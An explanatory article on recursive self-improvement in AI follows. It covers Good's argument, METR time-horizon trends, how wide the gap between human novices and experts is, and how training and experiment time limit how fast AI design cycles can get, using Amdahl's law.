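# How fast AI could improve itself, and the compute and design time this would take

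## What recursive self-improvement is and how its speed is measured

Recursive self-improvement is when AI systems do some or all of the research that produces better AI systems, which then work on their own successors. The idea was a thought experiment for decades, but a modest form of it is now ordinary practice. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) lists cases in which AI found better algorithms for training neural networks, designed a faster way to multiply matrices, wrote code for new AI systems and ran the experiments that improve them.

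The open dispute is about how fast AI could improve itself. It might speed up AI research only somewhat, as better programming tools did, or it might go from the level of a human beginner to well past the best human experts within months. Which is closer to the truth depends on a handful of quantities, some of which researchers can measure at least roughly.

### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. With a little filling in, his argument runs:

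1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore design machines better than any human can.
3. Humans designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so that machine could design a better one.
4. The better machine would be a better designer still, and the step repeats.

Good left the fourth step implicit. He concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and that human intelligence would fall far behind.

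The premises don't determine how long each step takes or how much it gains. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, the next gain is 5%, the one after that is 2.5%, and the gains keep halving. Every machine designs a better one, as Good described, but the total improvement levels off at about 21%. Even large gains could come slowly if each design took ten years. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses formal models to reach the same conclusion, that Good's explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a shortage of some other input holds the process back.

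### Four different claims

Writers have used "recursive self-improvement" to mean very different things. The broadest usage that Cunningham and colleagues found covers almost any technology since the dawn of humanity, because people use tools to make better tools, while the narrowest covers only technology that has fully automated its own improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term to AI whether humans do nearly all the work of improving it or AI does all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon taper off. This usage is helpful because it doesn't assume a particular speed, but it requires separate names for the stronger claims.

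The weakest claim is that AI helps with AI research. This is already true, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) raised the possibility that AI had about doubled the pace of progress at that company. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.)

Full automation is the stronger claim that AI does all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from "automatability", the point at which AI could do the work as well as human researchers at equal cost. A company might pass that point and still employ people because of regulation or because organisations change slowly. Full automation also doesn't mean that progress keeps speeding up. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson, who models AI progress, expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster even if no further acceleration follows.

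Self-sustaining acceleration means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in compute, staff or other outside inputs. If a company's progress speeds up because it bought more chips, that does not show that the acceleration is self-sustaining.

Cunningham and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" in a strict sense, to mean AI capabilities going to infinity in finite time. Hardly anyone expects a real system to do that, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* treats the infinity as a sign that the model must stop matching reality before then. More loosely, the term means very fast AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. In a "software intelligence explosion", all the progress comes from better algorithms and data while the stock of chips stays fixed.

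A made-up example may help distinguish these. Suppose some measure of AI capability doubles once a year. AI assistance might shorten the doubling time to ten months, and full automation might shorten it to five, where it could stay. Under self-sustaining acceleration, each doubling takes less time than the one before. The first might take six months, the second three, the third two and the fourth one and a half, with the nth taking 6/n months. Progress would then speed up forever, but capability would be finite at every date. If each doubling instead took half as long as the one before (six months, three, one and a half, and so on), infinitely many doublings would occur within a year, which is an explosion in the strict sense.

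After eleven months, both of these sequences have completed exactly three doublings. An outside observer could barely tell them apart, so early data will rarely show whether an explosion in the strict sense is under way. The loose sense is the one that matters for most practical purposes.

### How developers build a model

Researchers start work on a new AI model with ideas for changing the structure of the neural network, the data, or the way the network learns. They test these ideas in small experiments, since many fail. The ideas that work go into a large training run, also called pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text by adjusting billions of internal numbers as it processes an enormous collection of text. In post-training, developers then show the model examples of instructions and good responses, and use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to make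 it better at things like programming and mathematics.

In the last stage, evaluation, testers find out what the model can do and whether it is safe to release. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a test that needs about 1,000 runs of the model. The runs take a day in theory, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment breaks, tasks need repairs, and human reviewers have to check for cheating.

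AI can contribute at every stage, but every stage also uses computing power, which the field calls compute. Training compute is used to train the final model. Experiment compute is used to test ideas, and Cunningham and colleagues note that it is often a large share of an AI company's total compute. Inference compute is used to run finished models, including any that are doing research. These uses compete for the same chips, so a company that runs more copies of its model as researchers has, all else being equal, less compute left for the experiments those researchers propose.

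### Efficiency, effective compute and elasticity

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so it rises when better algorithms let developers get the same result from fewer chips. If a certain level took 100 units of compute last year and takes 25 this year, algorithmic efficiency has quadrupled, or doubled twice. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which means efficiency doubled about every nine months. But this figure is for one old and fairly weak level of performance, and the gain may well differ for the large models that matter now.

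Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. A developer with three times the chips and algorithms that are four times as efficient has twelve times the effective compute. The measure conveniently puts hardware and software on one scale, but it can hide which of them produced an increase.

Elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1% and the others are held fixed. If 1% more researchers produce 0.5% more research, the elasticity is 0.5, and doubling the number of researchers multiplies research output by about 1.4. Economists like elasticities because those around a feedback loop can be combined into a single figure. AI progress sustains its own acceleration when that figure is greater than one.

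### Measures of speed

The simplest measure of speed is doubling time, which works for any quantity with a natural zero, such as compute or algorithmic efficiency. A shrinking doubling time is direct evidence of acceleration.

Forecasters often prefer to measure speed by how many years of past progress fit into one year. If algorithmic efficiency has been tripling annually and then rises 27-fold in twelve months, that year held three years of progress, because three triplings make 27. The result depends on which past years are used for comparison, so a forecast of "ten years in one" means little unless the forecaster names them. This measure differs from uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply one researcher's or engineer's output. Engineers who write code three times as fast do not necessarily make AI progress three times as fast, because coding is only part of the job.

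Capability has no natural unit, so researchers have had to build one. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a record 174, which *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes as above the earlier trend for reasoning models.

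Speed on such a scale is measured in points per year. For example, a forum commenter, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, read a trend of 29 points a year off METR's graph of a capability index for Anthropic's models. If that reading is right, a gap of 1.6 points is worth about three weeks of progress.

A single score also averages over differences between skills. In Lee's breakdown, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Fable 5.1 overall but lower on software engineering (164 to 167), which is probably closer to what AI research needs. High scores also do not guarantee useful work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own operations. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

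### Time horizon

METR's time horizon scores models in units of human working time. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long their successful attempts take. AI models then try the same tasks. For each model, METR fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time the task takes humans. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

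A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours; models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The model succeeds on about half of such tasks on average, but its chances vary from task to task. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the problem, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire could do in two hours, which is less than an experienced employee would get done. The tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a computer can check.

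*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published in November, gives the latest figures. Time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 the figure was about an hour. Doubling every 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by ten in a year. For 2019 to 2025, METR (2026) had found a doubling time of around seven months, which multiplies it by a little over three in a year.

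The doubling time is much more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran an analysis of METR's data with the uncertainty in the human times included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A plausible systematic error in the human times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Even without that error, the uncertainty can be very large. Early in 2026, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, according to Cotra (2026) in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. Cotra had guessed in January that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she thought this much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess, though METR had changed the tasks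 in between, so the comparison is only rough.

Equal multiples may also not represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models passed 30 minutes some time ago, so the problem affects the older part of the trend more than the current pace.

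The technology writer Ramez Naam raises a bigger worry in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), arguing that the trend does not carry over to real research. He compared 80%-reliability horizons extrapolated from ECI scores with those that OpenAI and Google reported from work inside the companies, and found the extrapolations 33 and 41 times too long. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated one. METR's own update supports this for work that calls for judgement. Its staff scored evaluations designed by AI models and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). So the 3.6-month doubling time is good evidence of the pace on well-defined technical tasks, but much weaker evidence about research as a whole.

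### What a fast outcome needs

For AI to go from a beginner's level to beyond the best experts within months, mainly through its own research, most of the following would have to hold:

- The human range, meaning the distance in ability between a beginner and the best human experts at a task, is narrow compared with the steps by which AI improves.
- Design time, the calendar time from starting work on a new AI system to having it ready to work on the next one, is short or can become so.
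- Returns to research hold up, so that new ideas do not become harder to find faster than AI adds research effort.
- Extra research labour can make up for a shortage of compute for experiments.
- Where it cannot, developers can find the money, chips and electricity to keep adding compute.
- Useful training data does not run out, and AI acquires the judgement to choose which problems are worth working on.

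## How wide the gap is between novices and experts

People usually judge intelligence on a scale that runs from the slowest person they know to someone like Einstein. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, thinks that scale is far too short. His 2008 essay *My Childhood Role Model*, on the site Read the Sequences, includes a longer line with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the "village idiot" and Einstein all near the left end, and most of the line to Einstein's right. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that, from a less human-centred viewpoint, a dumb person and a clever one have "nearly indistinguishable minds" (quoted on organism.earth).

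If the line also measures how hard each level is to build, AI would pass through the human level quickly. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander illustrated this in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a 2017 post on his blog Slate Star Codex. In his example, AI might match a mouse in 2020, a chimpanzee in 2030, an average person on 1 January 2040 and Einstein the next day.

The argument has three steps:

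1. Human brains are nearly identical, compared with the differences between species or between possible minds.
2. The engineering effort needed to take AI from the weakest human level to the strongest is therefore small.
3. AI will therefore cross the human range in very little time.

Yudkowsky's essay makes the first claim explicitly. It doesn't estimate how long AI would take to cross the gap, and is mainly about how much smarter than Einstein a mind could be. *The range of human intelligence*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, describes the claim about speed as an extension that people sometimes add. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter disputed Yudkowsky's diagram as early as 2006, when he saw it at a conference and told Yudkowsky that Einstein belonged far off to the right.

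### Similar brains, different abilities

To support the first step, Yudkowsky argues that Einstein and the village idiot both have a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, and differ at most by some minor genetic tweaks. The anatomy is hard to dispute, but a mouse also has a hippocampus and a cerebellum, so we can't infer from shared parts that two brains are close in ability.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts accepts that human brains are alike but denies that much follows from it. In *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, Grace (2015) imagines a yard full of rocket cars that look the same. Some do hundreds of miles an hour, while others can barely crawl because, say, the fuel tank is broken. Fixing a broken one might take an afternoon. Someone building a car from nothing may reach two miles an hour, matching the slowest cars in the yard, and still be two centuries from building a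 fast one. The broken cars, unlike the home-made one, already contain almost all the design work that a fast car needs.

The same reasoning applies to dead people. Grace points out that a dead person's brain closely resembles a living one, yet AI passed the level of a dead human long ago without quickly surpassing living people.

Grace also suggests that people differ so much because every generation brings new harmful mutations, which natural selection removes only gradually. This would produce a spread of abilities whether better brains were easy or nearly impossible to design, so the spread is poor evidence about the difficulty of the design problem. She allows that the spread would be better evidence if the harm done by a typical mutation corresponded to the difficulty of designing a small improvement.

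I take this to be fatal to the second step as a deduction.

The analogy does not make a slow crossing from novice to expert level any more likely, and AI Impacts concedes that human variation alone supports almost no conclusion about the pace of AI. The analogy also doesn't settle which kind of car a weak AI model resembles. If the model is weak because its developer trained it too briefly, the problem is easy to fix, and more compute may greatly improve the same design. The model is like the home-made car if its design lacks something that even the slowest people have.

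### How much people differ

AI Impacts distinguishes performance from development effort, which is how hard it is to build a machine that performs at a given level. Development effort determines how long AI takes to get from novice to expert level, but nearly all the data are about performance.

Those data suggest a wide range. AI Impacts cites a 1957 study in which the physicist William Shockley found that the top researchers in a laboratory were often at least ten times as productive as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored zero and someone scored 100. These comparisons leave out everybody who never entered the field. On most tasks some people can do nothing at all, so human performance extends to the bottom of the scale. AI Impacts concludes that the human range is large relative to the space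 below it.

The psychologist David Wechsler found a much narrower spread in 1935. On abilities measured in natural units, including physical ones such as running, the best person in a thousand often did only two or three times as well as the worst.

Both findings can be true, because research output depends on many abilities whose effects multiply. Someone who is a third better than a colleague at each of eight necessary skills will produce about ten times as much (1.33^8 ≈ 10). Modest gains in every skill could therefore lift an AI model from mediocre to outstanding, but a single skill near zero would keep its output low.

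### How long past crossings took

Past AI progress provides a more direct test of the third step. AI Impacts measured how long AI took to go from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best humans, or as close to that range as the records allow. The table shows the results from AI Impacts (2020), with their end points.

| Task | From | To | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner | Superhuman | About 49 |
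| Go | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 |
| English draughts | Beginner | Superhuman | Over 30 |
| StarCraft, a strategy video game | Beginner | High professional | About 20 |
| ImageNet, a test of labelling photographs | Untrained human | Trained human | 3 |

The chess figure depends on Elo ratings, a system in which the gap between two players' ratings predicts their results. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) sets the beginner's level at 800 and dates the first program that good to 1957, based on a graph whose sources are unknown. Another unsourced graph shows a machine above 1,000 in 1950, but AI Impacts chose the later date to avoid exaggerating the crossing time. The end point is 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2,902, above the highest human rating as of 2020, Magnus Carlsen's 2,882. Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov isn't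 the end point because winning one match does not establish a higher rating.

Grace (2020) had even less evidence for Go in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Early programs had no ratings because they rarely played in human tournaments. She relied on informed guesses that programs were better than beginners by 1987, and took 2017, when AlphaGo beat the world's top-ranked player, as the end of the crossing period. The ImageNet range is defined more narrowly than the others, running only from an untrained person to a trained one.

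Decades are much longer than the single day between 1 and 2 January, but the averages hide some periods of fast progress. Alexander notes that in September 2015, no program had ever beaten a professional Go player in an even game. Six months later, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. A new method took months to cross the professional part of the range, after older methods had taken decades to cross the rest.

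Board games may also be poor guides to general AI. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, suggests that faster hardware drove most of the progress in chess and Go, whereas better algorithms or more data might drive general AI. She also suspects that human-like thinking gains more from extra hardware than chess programs do. Each doubling of hardware added only 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program. Doubling the size of a brain would increase it by about seven standard deviations. Brain size and intelligence have a correlation of about a third, so a doubling would predict roughly two standard deviations more intelligence, or perhaps 300 Elo points. At that rate, going from a rating of 800 to Carlsen's record would take about seven doublings of hardware instead of 35 to 69. Grace calls the calculation very rough, and a correlation among people may not predict the effect of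 adding brain tissue, and is even less likely to predict the effect of adding chips.

A more basic worry is that people did the research behind all these crossings of the human range. AI Impacts accepts that the old crossing times are less informative if the gains come from recursive self-improvement, but it thinks the width of the human range relative to the range of ability below it should still matter.

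### Alexander's attempts to reconcile the two views

Alexander believed Yudkowsky's argument until he saw Grace's data. He thought her mutation theory could explain why people differ, but he was still puzzled because the difference between a mouse and an average person seemed immeasurably greater than the difference between that person and Einstein. His post considers other explanations.

Perhaps people are so bad at chess because the brain did not evolve for it. Alexander compares the brain to a powerful gaming computer that has been locked so that it runs only Minecraft. A child who needs a calculator can build one out of Minecraft blocks, but it manages only a few operations a second. If so, a chess beginner would be using hardly any of the brain's capacity, and the wide range of chess ability would be weak evidence about intelligence. The theory predicts a narrow range for tasks that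 suit the brain, such as recognising objects and moving around them. Alexander thought self-driving cars contradicted it, since by 2017 they had been stuck for some time between the worst and the best human drivers.

Another possibility is that AI far surpasses people at some parts of a task and fails at others, so its average ability falls in the human range even though it rarely has human-level ability at any one part. A self-driving car, for example, has excellent reflexes but may not cope with ice. Alexander accepted that this happens but found it suspicious that the average would fall in the human range so often.

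His preferred explanation requires abandoning Yudkowsky's diagram. On a hypothetical "zoological IQ" scale, a mouse might score 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The human range would then cover three quarters of the distance from zero to Einstein. A project that took five years to reach the chimpanzee's score would need 45 more to reach Einstein's at the same pace, and over 37 of those would come after it passed the village idiot's.

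Brain measurements don't settle whether such a scale is realistic, because the answer depends on whether one compares ratios or differences. The encephalisation quotient, which compares brain size with body size, is about 0.5 for mice, 2.5 for chimpanzees and 7.5 for humans. The chimpanzee figure is five times the mouse figure, while the human figure is only three times the chimpanzee figure. But the difference between humans and chimpanzees is 5 points, compared with 2 between chimpanzees and mice.

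Alexander thought a wide range had a worrying implication. Evolution produced the human lead over other animals in a short time, so intelligence may be easy to scale up once the basic design exists, much as a hydrogen bomb is hard to invent but easy to enlarge. He admitted that progress in chess and self-driving cars had looked nothing like this.

### Whether general models cross faster

Yearly results from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for people under 20, track the progress of more general systems. In July 2024, two specialised Google DeepMind systems together scored 28 out of 42, enough for a silver medal, though they needed up to three days for some problems. A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35. The South China Morning Post reported that AI had crossed the gold-medal threshold for the first time, using general-purpose models that reasoned in ordinary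 language. The Olympiad certified Google's result, while OpenAI tested its model outside the competition, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

*RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) reported that AI first achieved a perfect score at the maths Olympiad in July 2026. The Chinese companies Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote) and Huawei both announced scores of 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 human contestants got a perfect score, according to *Наздогнав людей* (2026), from the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the same problems to four other AI systems and reported that all four had perfect scores.

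AI thus went from a silver-medal score to a perfect one in two years. A silver medallist is one of the best young mathematicians in the world, so this covers only the upper part of the range. It is harder to say when AI reached a beginner's level, but any plausible date in the early 2020s means that it crossed the range in well under ten years, compared with 49 in chess. The range in mathematics also extends above the Olympiad, to research. In 2025 Junehyuk Jung, a mathematician at Brown University and visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, told the South China Morning Post that AI was less than a year from helping mathematicians solve open research problems. This has proved correct.

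Other skills are improving at different speeds. METR's time horizon has grown rapidly, yet the models Hong tried still fell short of an employee's standard on everyday work. Alexander's theory of uneven sub-abilities fits this better than it fit the evidence in 2017. It also means that AI takes longer to cross the human range overall than in any one skill, because the overall crossing starts when the first skill enters that range and ends when the last one leaves it.

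In 2025 a user of X wrote that Yudkowsky's chart, which showed a tiny gap between a village idiot and Einstein, had turned out completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, partly out of youthful idealism. Some readers thought he had conceded too much, since his essay was about intelligence above Einstein's. He replied that he really had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from apparently a village idiot to apparently Einstein, but he conceded nothing about the range above Einstein.

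He also disputed that the gap was large, putting it at less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years. He suggested that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only in 2024, with OpenAI's GPT-4o or o1, and said that a peer had made a clear bet against him on this point and lost. Five years is short on that scale, but in his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson he had expected AI to pull far ahead of everything else in "weeks or hours", which is far less time.

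Measured by effort, the range is probably wider than the 7% figure suggests. Developers now spend far more on AI each year than they did in the 1950s, so five recent years contain much more than 7% of the work. This also makes quick crossings by recent models weak evidence for Yudkowsky's diagram, because AI can cross even a wide range quickly when progress is fast.

Some defenders of the diagram offer the reverse explanation for the slowness. They argue that current models learn mainly by imitating human writing, so they quickly reach roughly human level and then slow down, because text that would teach a model to be a genius is much scarcer than text by ordinary people. On this view, a different kind of AI might not slow down there. That may be so, but the time-horizon trend has, if anything, steepened.

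### Two senses of "negligible"

The gap between novices and experts could become negligible because AI crosses it quickly, or because AI ends up so far above it that both look equally weak. Yudkowsky made concessions only about the crossing time. His essay was about AI ending up far above both groups, and its examples were imaginary minds such as a planet-sized computer.

In chess, the gap between a beginner and the best human player is wide on the Elo scale, even though it makes little difference to the result against a top program. Programs took 49 years to cross the human range, and by July 2020 the best had a rating of 3,558. That is 676 points above Carlsen's peak, but only about a third of the distance between Carlsen and a beginner. Under the Elo formula, Carlsen at his peak would score about one point in fifty games against such a program, and a beginner practically none. These comparisons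 are approximate because ratings for people and programs come from separate lists.

AI systems can also go quickly from novice to expert level on a test and then reach its maximum score. The maximum at the International Mathematical Olympiad is 42, so we can't tell from the 2026 results how far the systems are ahead of the best human contestants, if they are ahead at all.

General intelligence has no accepted scale, so claims about how far AI could surpass humans are hard to check. A commenter on Overcoming Bias' *Did Hofstadter explain the remark?* proposed the "sentience quotient", a logarithmic scale on which all humans score about 13 and a superintelligence could reach 50. As another commenter objected, it measures information processing rather than intelligence. Forecasters such as Ryan Greenblatt instead try to estimate how far above the top experts AI would be in practice.

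### Width divided by rate

In the simplest case, the time AI takes to cross the range between novices and experts is the width of that range divided by the rate of progress. Chess programs took 49 years to cross it, gaining 2,102 Elo points from 1957 to 2006, an average of about 43 a year. After passing the best humans, they sped up only slightly, gaining about 47 points a year until 2020.

Suppose the gap between novices and experts is 49 steps wide and AI starts by covering one step a year. If that rate stays constant, AI takes 49 years to cross the gap, and a gap half as wide would take half as long.

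If the rate doubles each year, AI covers 1 step in the first year, then 2, 4, 8 and 16, which makes 31 after five years. It covers the remaining 18 a little over halfway through the sixth year, so the full range takes about five and a half years. After four years AI has covered 15 steps, less than a third of the range, and it then covers the other 34 in about nineteen months. In the fourth year, an observer could reasonably conclude that AI would not match experts for a long time.

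The width of the gap matters much less in this case. After *n* years AI has covered 2ⁿ − 1 steps, so halving the range to 24.5 steps saves only about one year, compared with more than 24 at a constant rate. Yudkowsky and Grace could disagree by a factor of two about the width and still expect almost the same date if they agreed about the acceleration.

Even if AI's rate of improvement doubled every year, it would not go from novice to expert within months. At the starting pace, crossing that range would take 588 months. If the rate doubled every month, AI would make 511 months' worth of that progress in the first nine months and finish early in the tenth. For that to happen, whoever does the research would have to turn each improvement into a better working system within weeks.

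## Design time: how long it takes to build the next system

Design times may themselves shrink as AI improves. Suppose AI does all the design work and each generation thinks twice as fast as the one before it. If the first design takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Each term covers half the time left before the four-year mark, so infinitely many generations fit within four years. This is the oldest argument for extreme speed that includes actual durations, which Good's argument lacked.

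### Where the series comes from

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, expected self-improving AI to arrive between 1991 and 2045. His argument started from Moore's law, the trend for computing speed to double at regular intervals, which relied on the work of human engineers. If AI took over that work, each doubling would also make the AI work twice as fast, so the next doubling would take half as long.

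Yudkowsky put the argument more briefly in a 1996 essay, "Staring into the Singularity". He wrote that computing speed doubles "every two subjective years of work", a rule the philosopher David Chalmers quotes in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). A subjective year is a year as the researcher experiences it, so an AI researcher running at twice human speed experiences two in one calendar year. Yudkowsky thought the argument required only faster researchers, not more intelligent ones.

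Hanson (1996) replied on a mailing list that computer power is not the same thing as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown that computer power doubles every two subjective years. The first objection is weaker, since Yudkowsky had already assumed AI as good as human researchers, and a researcher who runs twice as fast doesn't have to be smarter to finish sooner. The second is serious because the two-year figure came from calendar time, which the industry also spent building factories and testing materials, so we can't tell how much of each doubling period was spent thinking.

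Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's essay carried the label "obsolete" by 2010. In a later essay, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky imagined giving Intel's engineers sealed computers from about ten years in the future. He doubted that this would speed up Moore's law much, because computing speed was not what held the engineers back. But this thought experiment is about faster tools for the engineers, while the original argument was about speeding up the engineers themselves.

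Chalmers separated two ideas that Yudkowsky's readers tended to treat as one. In a "speed explosion" machines get faster without limit, while in an intelligence explosion they get smarter, and either could happen without the other. He also described a combined version, in which each machine needs two subjective years to build one that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent. The second figure assumes that intelligence can be measured on a scale where such ratios are meaningful, which Chalmers granted for the sake of argument.

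He did not think the series could run forever, because the laws of physics limit both speed and intelligence, but he saw no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near those limits. He allowed decades for the step from human-level AI to AI smarter than any human, and thought that software, rather than hardware, was the main obstacle to reaching human level.

The total design time can stay finite even if speed doesn't double with each generation. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* recounts the roboticist Hans Moravec's calculation of how much slower the growth can be. If the speeds of successive generations go up as 1, 2, 3, 4, the design times are 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on, and their sum grows slowly but without limit. If the speeds go up as 1, 4, 9, 16, the sum comes to about 3.3 years. The conclusion is therefore fairly robust to the rate at which thinking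 speeds up, but much less robust to the series' other assumption, that design time consists entirely of thinking.

### Adding a fixed three months

Suppose that each generation also needs three months of training and testing, which faster thinking can't shorten. The series then looks like this:

| Generation | Thinking | Training and testing | Total | Time since the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 3 months | 27 months | 2.3 years |
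| 2 | 12 months | 3 months | 15 months | 3.5 years |
| 3 | 6 months | 3 months | 9 months | 4.3 years |
| 4 | 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 4.8 years |
| 5 | 6 weeks | 3 months | 4.5 months | 5.1 years |
| 10 | 1.4 days | 3 months | 3 months | 6.5 years |

Ten generations take about six and a half years instead of just under four. Twenty take nine years, and a hundred take 29. Because the pace can never exceed four generations a year, infinitely many generations can't finish in a finite time.

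Computer scientists know this effect as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who made the point in 1967 about machines with many processors. If a fraction *p* of a job goes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In the first generation, thinking takes 24 of the 27 months, so *p* is 8/9. Thinking ten times as fast cuts the total to 5.4 months, a fivefold gain. Thinking a hundred times as fast gives only an 8.3-fold gain. Even instant thinking would leave the other three months, so the gain can't exceed ninefold.

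Even under this law, a speed that doubles every three months rises 16-fold in a year, which is far faster than Moore's law. The law also limits only the number of generations, not how much each one achieves. After ten generations, the AI thinks 1,024 times as fast as at the start, so it does 256 subjective years of thinking in the three months its successor takes to train. That might produce far bigger improvements per generation, or it might not, if ideas become harder to find.

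Amdahl's law also doesn't require the three months of training to stay fixed. By the tenth generation, doubling the speed of thought saves less than a day, much less than cutting a week from training would, so any sensible developer would use its fast AI systems to shorten training.

Developers can overlap the steps by designing new models while others train. With enough chips, they could start a training run every week, and new models would then appear weekly. But each would be designed by AI at least three months older, because nobody can use a model as a researcher until it finishes training. Overlap therefore helps developers get more out of each generation of AI researchers without shortening the time from a model to the successor it designs.

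The series may also be too slow at the beginning. It gives AI only one doubling of speed per generation, so the first design takes two years. But AI can also add researchers, as Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They estimated that the compute used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it. Copies working in parallel get less done per hour of work than a single faster copy would, but they might still cut two years of thinking to a few weeks straight away. Steps other than thinking would then take up most of the design time from the first generation onwards.

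### How long the steps take

Training is the best-documented of these steps. Davidson's research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimates that a leading model's training run takes about three months and that leading models come one to two years apart. For hardware, *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives rough delays for making chips and building chip factories, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds the shortest and longest estimates. The figures below for experiments and data centres are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

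| Step | Rough duration | What faster thinking can shorten |
|---|---|---|
| Improving the software around a model, such as its prompts and tools | Seconds upwards | Nearly all of it |
| One experiment | Hours to weeks | Choosing it and setting it up |
| One METR evaluation | 1 to 2 weeks | Repairs and review, but not the day or so of computing |
| Training a leading model | About 3 months | Nothing directly, though better algorithms can shorten later runs |
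| Building a data centre | Months to years | Planning |
| Replacing the stock of AI chips with a new design | About a year | The design work beforehand |
| Building a chip factory | Years | Planning |
| Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines | Decades | Much of the research, but not the physical trials |

Davidson's two figures give a quick estimate of what faster thinking alone could achieve. If training takes three months of a 12-month generation, Amdahl's law caps the speed-up at 4 times, or 8 times if the generation takes 24 months. These caps are generous because they count everything except the training run as thinking. If researchers in the 24-month case also spend seven months waiting for experiments to finish, ten months remain however fast they think, and the cap falls to 2.4 times.

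In late 2026, developers release models more than once a year. But a company can build several releases on one pretraining run, so frequent releases don't prove that a generation has become that much shorter.

Experiments are the step whose duration is hardest to estimate. A trial on a small model may finish the same afternoon, while a realistic test of a new training method can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. Researchers who think faster can choose better experiments and abandon hopeless ones early, but once an experiment is running, its speed depends on the chips. Eth and Davidson note that better algorithms have in the past reduced the compute needed for experiments as well as training runs, so this step can get shorter too, but through such discoveries rather than faster thinking.

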